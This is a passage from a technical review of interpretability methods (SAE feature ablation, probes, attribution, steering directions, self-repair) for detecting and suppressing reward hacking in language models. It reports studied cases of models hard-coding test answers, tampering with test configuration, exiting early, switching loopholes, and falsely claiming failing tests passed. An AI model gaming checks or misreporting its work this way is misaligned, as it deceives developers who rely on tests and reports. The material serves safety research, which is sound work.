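| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
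|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most effective set of features was chosen using the probe, without any gradients. The researchers trained a sparse set of weights to pick out the features that contributed most to the probe's score, based on both their alignment with the probe and their activity. Only three of the 16 features in this set were also among the 16 best aligned with the probe. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's output. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing targets by alignment alone, but it doesn't show that probes are useless for choosing them.

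The random features are a weak comparison because they were matched only in number. Most SAE features are inactive at any given token, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. If 100 of the 16,384 features were active at a token, a random set of 16 would contain an active one only about 9% of the time. The best-aligned features are a more informative comparison. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, but flipped half as many answers.

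The flips did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers' explanation is that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

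Part of the imbalance arises because the unedited model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left few "False" answers to flip. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller difference than between the raw counts of 86 and four. Because the model answered "True" to nearly everything, it was also not closely following the instruction to lie, so the features may have more to do with a preference for "True" than with deception.

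### A probe for hard-coded solutions

The same researchers tried their method on a published probe for Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from solutions that hard-code the answers to visible tests. Ablating the features most aligned with this probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, but almost none on the real activation.

The reason is that most of the probe's signal was in the SAE's reconstruction error, which only a probe on the raw activation can detect. The paper's appendix gives a probe margin of 3.84 on the raw activation, with 1.00 from the features and 2.84 from the error, so the SAE preserved only 26% of the signal.

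Suppose a hard-coded solution has exactly these scores, and the probe classifies any positive score as hard-coding. Suppose also that three features produce the 1.00 by contributing 1.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Ablating the largest one gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score from features | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Score from reconstruction error | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Total score | 3.84 | 2.34 |

The score becomes negative and the prediction flips on the reconstruction alone, but the total is still well above zero on the real activation. Even ablating all three features would leave a total of 2.84, because feature ablation does not change the reconstruction error.

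Choosing features more carefully did not solve the problem. With sparse weights trained as before, ablating the top 50 features flipped 32.7% of predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activation. The highest flip rate on the real activation was 4.5%, with 100 features ablated.

This test measured the probe's predictions, not how often the model hard-coded answers. The part of the activation that the SAE missed might drive the cheating, or it might only help the probe recognise it. A developer can calculate how much of the probe's score comes from the SAE features before ablating anything. If they account for only a quarter of it, ablating them is a poor way to remove whatever the probe detects, and a failed ablation would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

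### Activity can lead to causal features

Features chosen for their activity sometimes have large causal effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied tasks that Gemma-2-2B has to learn from its prompt. In one task, Word Content, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell" together. The model then has to give the label for a list that contains the trigger words among others.

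The researchers kept features that were active at the final token in at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, and excluded features tied to particular prompts. Nine features in a TopK SAE qualified. Ablating all nine, with the reconstruction error left in place, reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating sets of nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at an average of 93.6% over 20 trials. The large drop therefore came from removing these particular features, not from removing active features in general.

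The choice of SAE made a big difference. With a ReLU SAE on the same task, ablating 25 features reduced accuracy only to 76.5%, compared with 93.4% for matched random features. A weak result from one SAE may reflect how that SAE divides the activation into features.

This experiment only had to lower accuracy, which can be done by breaking something the task depends on. Repairing reward hacking is harder because it requires stopping the cheating while leaving honest work intact. Some of the nine features also qualified on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt, so ablating them might damage other abilities.

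Such features can also be hard to recognise by their effects. Hoang and colleagues found that ablating the same feature in different prompts usually changed the scores of different next tokens. This makes sense if the feature helps copy whatever value the prompt contains, but it means an investigator couldn't identify the feature from a fixed list of words it promotes.

### Attributing an answer to features

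OpenAI's interpretability team originally compared a model before and after faulty training and picked the features whose activity had changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that these features may not cause the fault, so the method could miss the ones that do. The team tried to improve on it by estimating which features caused a particular answer.

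Their alternative starts from a prompt to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one. For a bad answer with log-loss $L$ (which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable), the attribution to feature $i$ at prompt token $t$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_i\big) .$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $h_t$, and $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts. The formula estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation were set to its average along $d_i$. Unlike the gradient ranking, it gives a high score only to a feature that could promote the answer and is unusually active. For example, a feature with $g_t \cdot d_i = -2$ scores zero if the activation is at its average along $d_i$, while one with $g_t \cdot d_i = -0.5$ scores 1.5 if the activation is 3 above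 average.

The researchers averaged this attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the same average for a good answer to the same prompt. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the activations on its tokens are identical, and the two attributions differ only through the gradients.

They tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by activation difference, and GPT-5 graded the results. Attribution gave better targets for both models. More of its features could steer the faulty model towards good behaviour or a separate model towards the fault, and the average change was larger.

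However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using gradients. The attribution method compared good and bad answers from one model, while the activation method compared two models, so some of the improvement may come from more closely matched examples.

Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, though on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. They chose up to ten features per task with each of several methods, then ablated them on new prompts. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than features chosen by the difference in class means in 24 of the 28, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence against using the difference in class means is therefore weaker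 than the evidence against the other methods.

When ablating a single feature had any effect, attribution also predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a probe. The probe scored low partly because it used only the final token. It predicted no change for any feature inactive there, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

An attribution is still an approximation based on small changes. In the same study, it became inaccurate for most features when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation. Making the edit is still necessary even when several attribution methods agree. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that agreement among the methods did not track their agreement with actual interventions.

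A feature with a strong effect may be too general to be a good target. In OpenAI's study, the same feature had the highest attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, but it seems to represent provocative, extreme language. Suppressing it might make the model less provocative without removing anything specific to either fault.

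Neither study tested reward hacking, but the method could be adapted to it. A developer could cut a coding transcript just before the special case, sample many continuations, and compare the attributions when the model cheats with those when it doesn't. The cut would have to be at a point from which the model sometimes cheats and sometimes doesn't.

### Controls for a causal claim

A drop in cheating after ablating a feature is weak evidence that the feature causes cheating unless it is compared with the effect of similar edits. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku, found that ablating the model's top-ranked SAE features disrupted its behaviour, which would have made the ranking look successful, but ablating random features was just as disruptive.

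The random features should be active at the same tokens as the target features, and removing them should change the activation by a similar amount. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen features to the control set until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the target features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with five others of similar magnitude at the same positions. Removing the features it studied, each tied to a single token, did more damage than removing their controls, even in the quarter with the lowest activations, so magnitude alone could not explain the effect.

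A feature's measured effect can also depend on the token where it is measured. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six closely related SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and found the token where each feature was most active, which is where researchers usually measure an ablation. That token was the same in any two of the SAEs for only 13.9% of features. Much of the apparent difference in a feature's effect between SAEs disappeared when Noël measured all six at the same tokens. For hard-coded answers, a researcher could avoid this problem by fixing the position in advance, for example at the token just before the special case.

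A successful edit does not confirm that the SAE has learned meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE whose decoder directions were random and frozen throughout training did surprisingly well on a causal editing test. Repeating the whole search with such an SAE would show how much of an edit's effect depends on the learned directions.

A failed ablation is also hard to interpret, because later layers may compensate or several features may carry the same information. Because of this redundancy, *Many Are My Names* (2026) favors steering in both directions, since adding a signal can reveal an effect even when other features carry the same signal. But steering along a direction can produce cheating even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to cheat.

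In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) address part of this problem by steering two models. They keep a feature only if pushing it one way makes a normal model misaligned and pushing it the other way makes a misaligned model behave better. They then compare the remaining features by the strongest effect each can produce while keeping the share of incoherent answers below a limit, such as 10%. Their work concerns emergent misalignment, but a developer could apply the same test to a model that hacks and a version of it from before it learned to hack.

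The direction of steering matters in these tests, and ranking features by $|w \cdot d_i|$ discards it. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* steered a correctly matched feature the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero, because the model's output could not go below zero.

A developer should judge an edit by the model's behaviour on tasks that were not used to choose the features. The test on hard-coded solutions showed that a change in a probe's score is not enough, and a lower rate of cheating is not enough either. On tasks with contradictory tests, the developer should also count how often the edited model writes an honest solution or reports the flawed test. The developer should then check that the model can still solve ordinary tasks with sound tests.

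## Does suppressing a feature or direction reduce reward hacking?

Researchers have reduced reward hacking in several models by editing their activations as they run, in one case from 27% of attempts to almost none. These experiments all edited plain linear directions, such as differences in means. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that ablates SAE features in a language model that hacks and then measures how often it still hacks.

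*IR$^3$* (2026), the closest work with SAEs, applies them to the scorer. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour, then trains an SAE on that function's activations. The score is a linear function of the activation, with weights $w$, so feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to it. An investigator can therefore see which features raise the score of a bad answer. The SAE's training loss also separately penalises reconstruction errors along $w$. This should help with the problem with the probe for hard-coded solutions, where most of the signal was in the reconstruction error.

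*Causal Reward Adjustment* removes the influence of suspect features on a reward model's scores. Better scores could help a developer choose between a model's answers or retrain the model, but they don't change a model that has already learned to reward hack.

### An SAE for monitoring, a plain direction for steering

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) reused the SAE-based monitor and the benign and hacking adapters from Wilhelm's earlier work, but ran the models as agents in a text game. They added actions to the game that let an agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete. The monitor used SAE features, but to steer the agents, the researchers subtracted a single direction, which they estimated by contrasting activations from the benign and hacking adapters.

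Steering at every token reduced the score that Qwen agents earned without completing the task. The score fell by 2.2 points for the adapter trained on 50% hacking data, 2.0 for the 10% adapter and 0.8 for the 5% adapter. These are selected results, and steering did not help in every setting. Wilhelm and Kao therefore treat steering as a test of whether the direction affects behaviour, not as a complete mitigation. The results they highlight also omit task success, so the steered agents may have cheated less partly because they did less overall.

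An adapter's average monitor score was a poor guide to how much reward hacking there was to remove. The adapter trained only on hacking data had the highest average, 0.97, but only 1.9% of its actions were exploits. The adapter trained on 50% hacking data averaged 0.89, and 45% of its actions were exploits.

### Removing what a model knows about its tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts to hack. They call this capability PRIME and divide it into three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and finding a way to pass the tests without solving the task.

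Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which they trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The tests that determined the reward were incomplete and had three loopholes. The model could return an object that claims to equal anything, exit the program early, or tamper with the test configuration file. A complete set of tests, which played no part in the reward, showed whether a solution really worked. The two scores, each between 0 and 1, divide solutions into four groups:

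| Outcome | Score on training tests | Score on complete tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustly honest | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| Narrowly honest | at least 0.8 | between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | at least 0.8 | below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | below 0.8 | any |

By the end of training, about 65% of the model's solutions were hacks.

To find a direction for each part of PRIME, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it might pass despite being wrong. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model answered. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The direction $v$ for each part is the mean activation where the answer scored at least 4 minus the mean where it scored at most 1. These difference-in-means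 directions, computed without an SAE, separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers on held-out examples with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

The researchers picked one layer for each direction and removed the activation's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $v$. They chose $\alpha$ on separate validation problems.

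Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, and adding them raised it. Removing random directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels, had less effect. If the edited model came from the end of training, when the hack rate was about 65%, it would still have hacked in roughly 39% of its solutions. Accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction for coding success reduced that accuracy to 0.44, so the test could detect damage.

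Beigi and colleagues nevertheless say the ablation is not a clean mitigation, because it also reduced narrowly honest solutions and increased ordinary failures. The extra failures may be acceptable, since a model that can't solve a problem should fail it instead of cheating. Losing narrowly honest solutions is worse, because they pass the training tests and do at least part of the real task. The ablation may have removed some of the model's ability to predict what a test will check, which is also useful for honest programming, for example to get the output format right.

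A model could keep its general coding skill and still become worse at working with tests. The small drop in accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the researchers measured accuracy without the evaluator. A developer who looked only at the hack rate and this accuracy score would have missed the problem.

### A direction from a few transcripts

Meek and colleagues had more success with Qwen3.5-27B, which they had not trained to cheat. They took the steering direction from 24 of its 42 successful hacks on ImpossibleBench tasks. The transcripts had up to 120 turns and roughly 80,000 tokens.

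For each transcript, they subtracted the mean activation of the other reasoning from the mean activation of the passages about hacking. Averaging these differences over the transcripts gave a hacking direction, $v_h$. The same procedure with passages where the model declined to hack gave $v_d$. Comparing passages from the same transcript prevents differences between tasks from affecting the result. The steering direction is

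$$u = \frac{\hat v_h - \hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h - \hat v_d \rVert} ,$$

where a hat means that the vector has been scaled to length one.

Subtracting the declining direction from the hacking direction cancels what they share, which may largely reflect being about to act. Because their cosine similarity is 0.35, their components along $u$ are −0.57 for declining and 0.57 for hacking.

The cancellation is incomplete, though, because passages where the model declined were more closely associated with finishing a turn than passages about hacking were. Pushing the model away from hacking therefore also pushes it to finish its turn and submit a failing solution. Submitting a failing solution to an impossible task counts as honest behaviour, so some of the improvement might come from the model giving up sooner.

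### Addition and capping

The researchers edited layer 35 at every reasoning token the model generated. If $p = u \cdot h$ is the activation's reading along $u$, the two main edits are

$$\text{addition:}\quad h' = h + s\,u, \qquad p' = p + s ,$$

$$\text{capping:}\quad h' = h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,u, \qquad p' = \min(p, \tau) .$$

Suppose one token has a reading of −3 and another has a reading of −10. Addition with $s = -4$ changes them to −7 and −14. A cap with $\tau = -8$ changes the −3 to −8 and leaves the −10 unchanged. Capping is meant to avoid disturbing tokens that are already far from hacking, but if $\tau$ is low enough, nearly every token exceeds it, and the cap gives all the tokens above it the same reading.

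Each edit was run 60 times on impossible tasks (30 tasks, twice each) and 60 times on the original versions of those tasks, which have sound tests. The table shows some of the results. "Neither" counts the remaining runs, including those where the model never submitted an answer, and may include failed attempts to hack.

| Edit | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
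| None | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Cap, $\tau = 0$ | 10% | 67% | 23% | 75% |
| Cap, $\tau = -8$ | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| Cap, $\tau = -16$ | 0% | 85% | 15% | 73% |
| Addition, $s = -4$ | 2% | 88% | 10% | 70% |
| Optimised direction, added at 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Prompt only | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

The researchers trained the optimised direction by gradient descent, instead of computing it from averages, so that it made 108 hacking sentences less likely and a few sentences about submitting honestly more likely. It had the best results, though the rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% is a difference of only four runs.

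Adding a direction that steers towards passages where the model cited written rules against reward hacking reduced hacking to 3%. Raising the reading to a minimum value instead, the reverse of capping, left at least 10% of runs as hacks.

The fall in hacking is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence about capability is weaker. The 90% confidence interval for the unedited model's solve rate is 65% to 83%, so the test could miss a loss of several percentage points. With a cap at −8, the model hacked in 14 fewer runs but submitted honestly in only seven more, a difference that the hack rate alone would not show. Capping also had no clear advantage over addition in these results, although it should change the model's activations less.

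### Other domains and the prompt

Meek and colleagues tested whether the edits transfer to 309 natural-language prompts from School of Reward Hacks. The unedited model hacked on 42% of them. Adding the coding direction $u$ with $s = -24$ reduced this to 28% and raised the share of honest and complete answers from 54% to 72%. The reduction is useful but much smaller than on coding tasks, and the strength was six times that used in the table. The researchers also needed 91 other prompts from the new domain to set the strengths.

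A direction optimised with new target sentences reduced hacking to 6%, but 11% of the answers were degenerate, up from 4% without steering. Retraining the direction for the new domain also makes this weaker evidence of transfer than the result with $u$.

The direction affects more than reward hacking. When the model wrote stories in which a character faced an awkward question, steering towards hacking made the character lie more often, and steering away from it had a weaker, opposite effect. Changing how fictional characters behave is an unwanted side effect, even though a developer might welcome more honesty from the model itself.

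The simplest method, adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the system prompt, worked almost as well as the best edits. It reduced hacking from 27% to 2%, with no visible loss in solved tasks. The researchers argue that prompts are fragile. In their test, most of the reduction disappeared when the user's first message said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any conflicting rule did not apply.

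The comparison included only the unedited model and the prompt, so it doesn't show that steering would have prevented cheating under the same instruction. The instruction also comes close to permitting cheating, so a model that followed it might be doing what the user asked rather than pursuing a high score on its own.

### The baseline for an SAE edit

These results set a demanding standard for editing SAE features. A plain direction from 24 transcripts can nearly eliminate hacking on similar tasks, and a prompt can do much the same without access to activations. If ablating an SAE feature reduced hacking on these tasks to 5%, it would do no better than a cap at −4, which also gave 5%, with 78% honest submissions and 77% of the original tasks solved.

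An SAE edit could be worth the extra work if it caused fewer side effects than a direction edit or transferred better to new kinds of hack, and it might also help where nobody has labelled examples. To compare the two fairly, a developer would apply them at the same layer and to the same tasks, adjusting their strengths until they reduced hacking equally. The developer could then compare how many honest submissions each edit produced and how much capability it removed. The developer would learn little from comparing a carefully chosen feature with a direction at one arbitrary strength, because a direction's effects depend so much on strength.

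### A direction built without examples of hacking

SAEs are not the only method that needs no labelled hacks. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that models cheat when a task is going badly. They had a model write 1,774 short stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, with the task going well in some stories and badly in others. The stories contained no hacking, and the model was told not to state how the task was going or use emotional words. The difference in mean activations between the two groups of stories gave a direction that the researchers call task badness. This method does need a good guess about what leads to hacking.

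Subtracting the direction from Qwen3.6-27B's activations at layer 51 reduced cheating on one impossible software task. The model cheated in 97% of runs without steering, 83% at a strength of 0.125, and 39% at 0.25, where strength is a fraction of the activation's length. On another task, adding the direction at 0.25 raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

Subtracting the task badness direction reduced cheating more than subtracting any of several others at the same strength of 0.25. A direction for desperation lowered the cheating rate to 64%, one for an impossible task lowered it to 80%, and one for nostalgia lowered it to 83%. A random direction had no effect. Since even the nostalgia direction reduced cheating, some of the 58-point reduction from task badness could come from disturbing the model with any meaningful direction. The comparison used only one task, so the ranking might change on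 others.

Results in other models were mixed. When GPT-OSS-20B could call a forbidden function that returned the answer, subtracting the task badness direction reduced hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase hacking. Steering reduced Gemma-4-31B's cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20%, but had no effect in a business task where cheating meant copying a competitor's work. That task's instructions did not clearly forbid opening the competitor's file, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction affects only cheating that the model recognises as cheating.

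The edits were also much larger than the changes that occur naturally. In Qwen, the activation's component along the direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of its length over the ten turns before a hack. This rise is about a tenth of the change made by steering at 0.25. The experiment shows that this direction can control cheating, but natural variation along it probably explains only part of why the model cheats.

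### When the agent stops noticing failure

Stronger steering reduced cheating to 10% at a strength of 0.375 and to zero at 0.5. But at 0.5, the agent stopped cheating partly because it no longer recognised test failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that a failing test had passed, even just after receiving output showing that the test had failed.

In runs without a hack, the agent pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies after a rejected submission at strength 0.25, 54% at 0.375 and 10% at 0.5. At 0.25, the agent still understood that the task was impossible and kept trying honest fixes. A false claim that the tests passed could be as harmful as a hack to someone relying on the agent's report.

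An ordinary capability check did not reveal that the agent had started to misread test results. At a strength of 0.5, the agent solved the version of the task with sound tests in all 20 runs. On that version, an agent that always believes its tests have passed will usually be right once it has written a correct solution. General benchmarks showed some damage, with scores falling by 5.8 percentage points on grade-school maths problems and 3.7 on a broad test of knowledge, but a developer could not infer the misreading from either drop.

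### Suppressing a direction during training

The edits to Qwen were made with its weights fixed, but Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried suppressing a direction while reinforcement learning was still rewarding the hack. They trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. They derived a direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In each pair, one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the work properly.

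Wu and Tang removed the positive part of each activation's component along this direction as the models generated answers, which is equivalent to a cap with $\tau = 0$. After training, Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 72.3% with the edit and 99.9% without it, and Llama-3.2-3B's was 53.4% with the edit and 78.9% without it. They suggest that training could still change the weights in ways that produced hacking without the blocked direction.

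Using the same direction to reduce the reward for suspicious answers worked better, with hack rates of 24.9% and 15.1%. This method changes what training reinforces, so it cannot repair a finished model by itself. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead to penalise answers that looked like hacks gave rates of 31.6% and 23.6%, so most of the benefit was available without reading the activations.

Suppressing the direction may also hurt performance when there is no hacking to prevent. Phi-4-mini trained without permission to rewrite tests solved 15.2% of LeetCode problems before the direction was suppressed and 12.6% after. Wu and Tang attribute the differences in this comparison to sampling variation, so the drop might not be real.

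### The cost of a real feature edit

Work on refusal gives some idea of the side effects that editing an SAE feature can have. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini. They found a feature that increased refusals, then held its activation at a fixed high value, leaving the reconstruction error in place.

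| Intervention | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests grade-school maths. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals can't explain the lower scores. The feature seems to affect abilities with no obvious connection to refusal. Prompting improved refusals less on these prompts but barely lowered the benchmark scores.

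Deleting a cheating feature might do less damage than forcing a feature to be active where it normally wouldn't be, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because ablation changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive. Deletion could do little harm if the feature responds only to special-casing a test, but much more if it also helps the model read ordinary test results. The refusal experiment doesn't show which case is more likely for reward hacking, but it does show that editing a feature can have effects beyond those its label suggests.

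### Following the runs that used to be hacks

To measure an edit's side effects, a developer needs to know what the model does in the cases where it used to cheat. On impossible tasks, each run can end in a hack, an honest submission or report, a false claim of success, or no submission. The changes in these four rates must add up to zero, so if hacking falls, at least one of the other rates must rise. With the cap at −8, half of the fall in hacking was offset by a rise in other runs without an honest submission.

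These totals can still hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose an edit turns 20 hacks into honest reports but 10 honest reports into false claims of success. There would be 20 fewer hacks and 10 more honest reports, which looks like a modest improvement. Running the same tasks several times before and after the edit would help reveal the 10 cases that became worse, and would show whether the model had stopped reporting broken tests that it used to report.

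A model might also replace one hack with another. Beigi and colleagues saw this when they closed two of three loopholes and continued training. The model moved to the remaining loophole, which then accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. Editing activations doesn't train the model, but a model that has already learned several hacks could still switch between them. If an edit stopped it from hard-coding answers and it began deleting tests, a monitor that checked only for hard-coded answers would detect no hacking.

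ImpossibleBench avoids much of this problem because any passing solution must be a hack, whatever method the model used. It can't detect a model that fails the tests and claims to have passed, so the developer also has to compare the model's final report with the test output. On solvable tasks, a solution that passes the visible tests may be legitimate, so the developer needs hidden tests to tell whether it is. Recording the type of each hack would show whether the edit reduced cheating in general or only the kind used to find the direction.

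## Why can cheating survive an ablation?

A developer can ablate a feature that helps cause cheating and still see the model cheat almost as often. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the ablated feature. The cheating may also depend on other features that the developer didn't ablate, or on the SAE's reconstruction error, which feature ablation leaves in place. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so none of this is relearning, in which further training brings a behaviour back.

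The right response depends on why the cheating survived. If it depends on several features, ablating more of them should work. If it depends on the reconstruction error, ablating features will not be enough, however many are chosen. If later layers compensate for the ablation, the developer may have found the right feature but underestimated its role in the cheating.

### Direct and total effects

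Each component that writes to the residual stream raises or lowers the logits of next tokens. A component's direct effect on a logit is the amount its own output adds while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in later components. Ablation measures the total effect, because the later layers run on the altered residual stream.

Suppose a model is about to write the special case for 7, and one component adds 2.0 to the logit of the token that begins it. A later neuron reads that component's output and subtracts 1.2 from the same logit. When an experimenter removes the component, the neuron has less input to respond to and subtracts only 0.2. The logit loses 2.0 and regains 1.0, so it falls by 1.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and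 the change in the ablated component's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -1.0 - (-2.0) = 1.0 .$$

How much the cheating token's logit falls can decide whether the model cheats. Suppose only two next tokens are likely, and the cheating one leads the honest one by 1.5 logits, which gives it a probability of 82%. If the cheating token loses the full 2.0, the honest token moves ahead and the probability of cheating falls to 38%. If it loses only 1.0, it stays ahead, at 62%.

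### The Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 Small, where some attention heads contributed more after the heads that normally did the same job were ablated. They suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. That model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

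The researchers used 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation) and measured the other layers' direct effects again. Each ablation used replacements from 15 other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

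McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to lower the logit by at least that layer's direct effect, since the ablation could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

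Late MLP layers also helped offset the loss. In the intact model, these layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was ablated. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLPs.

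Compensation of this size would weaken an ablation without cancelling it. If removing a feature left the cheating rate unchanged, self-repair could explain this only if the remaining 30% of the effect was too small to change which token the model chose. Logits can fall a good deal before the behaviour changes, so they would be worth checking before drawing that conclusion.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple mechanisms that an ablation can't tell apart, because in both, removing a component leaves the output unchanged. A later component may always cancel the first one's contribution, so that the first has no net effect, or it may stay inactive until the first one fails and then take over.

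### Repair on ordinary text

Factual recall is a narrow task, and removing a whole layer is a drastic edit, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads while models predicted ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens, and repeated the experiment on models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama. They averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to focus on cases where the head mattered.

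Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. For the same head, the rest of the model might make up for almost none of the ablated head's effect on one token and more than all of it on another, where the ablation improved the prediction. A developer who tested an edit on a handful of prompts could therefore misjudge its strength.

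Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a component often shortens the vector, which lowers the divisor to $S'$ and amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

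Even a small change in the divisor can matter. If the logit was 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. When Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation on one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and when they replaced the head's output with zeros, it exceeded 1 on all of them. They estimate that rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100.

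The 30% probably overstates how much LayerNorm helps a cheat survive. The equation gives a new logit of $(S/S')(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$, apart from a constant bias, and the same factor multiplies the logit of every next token. Rescaling therefore widens the gaps between logits without changing their order. If the ablation drops the cheating token's logit below the honest token's, rescaling can't reverse that, even though the cheating token's logit would appear partly repaired.

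### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identified works like the neuron in the worked example. Some neurons in late MLP layers counteract what an earlier component has written, which is called erasure. Removing the earlier component also removes what triggers the erasure, so the erasure weakens, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

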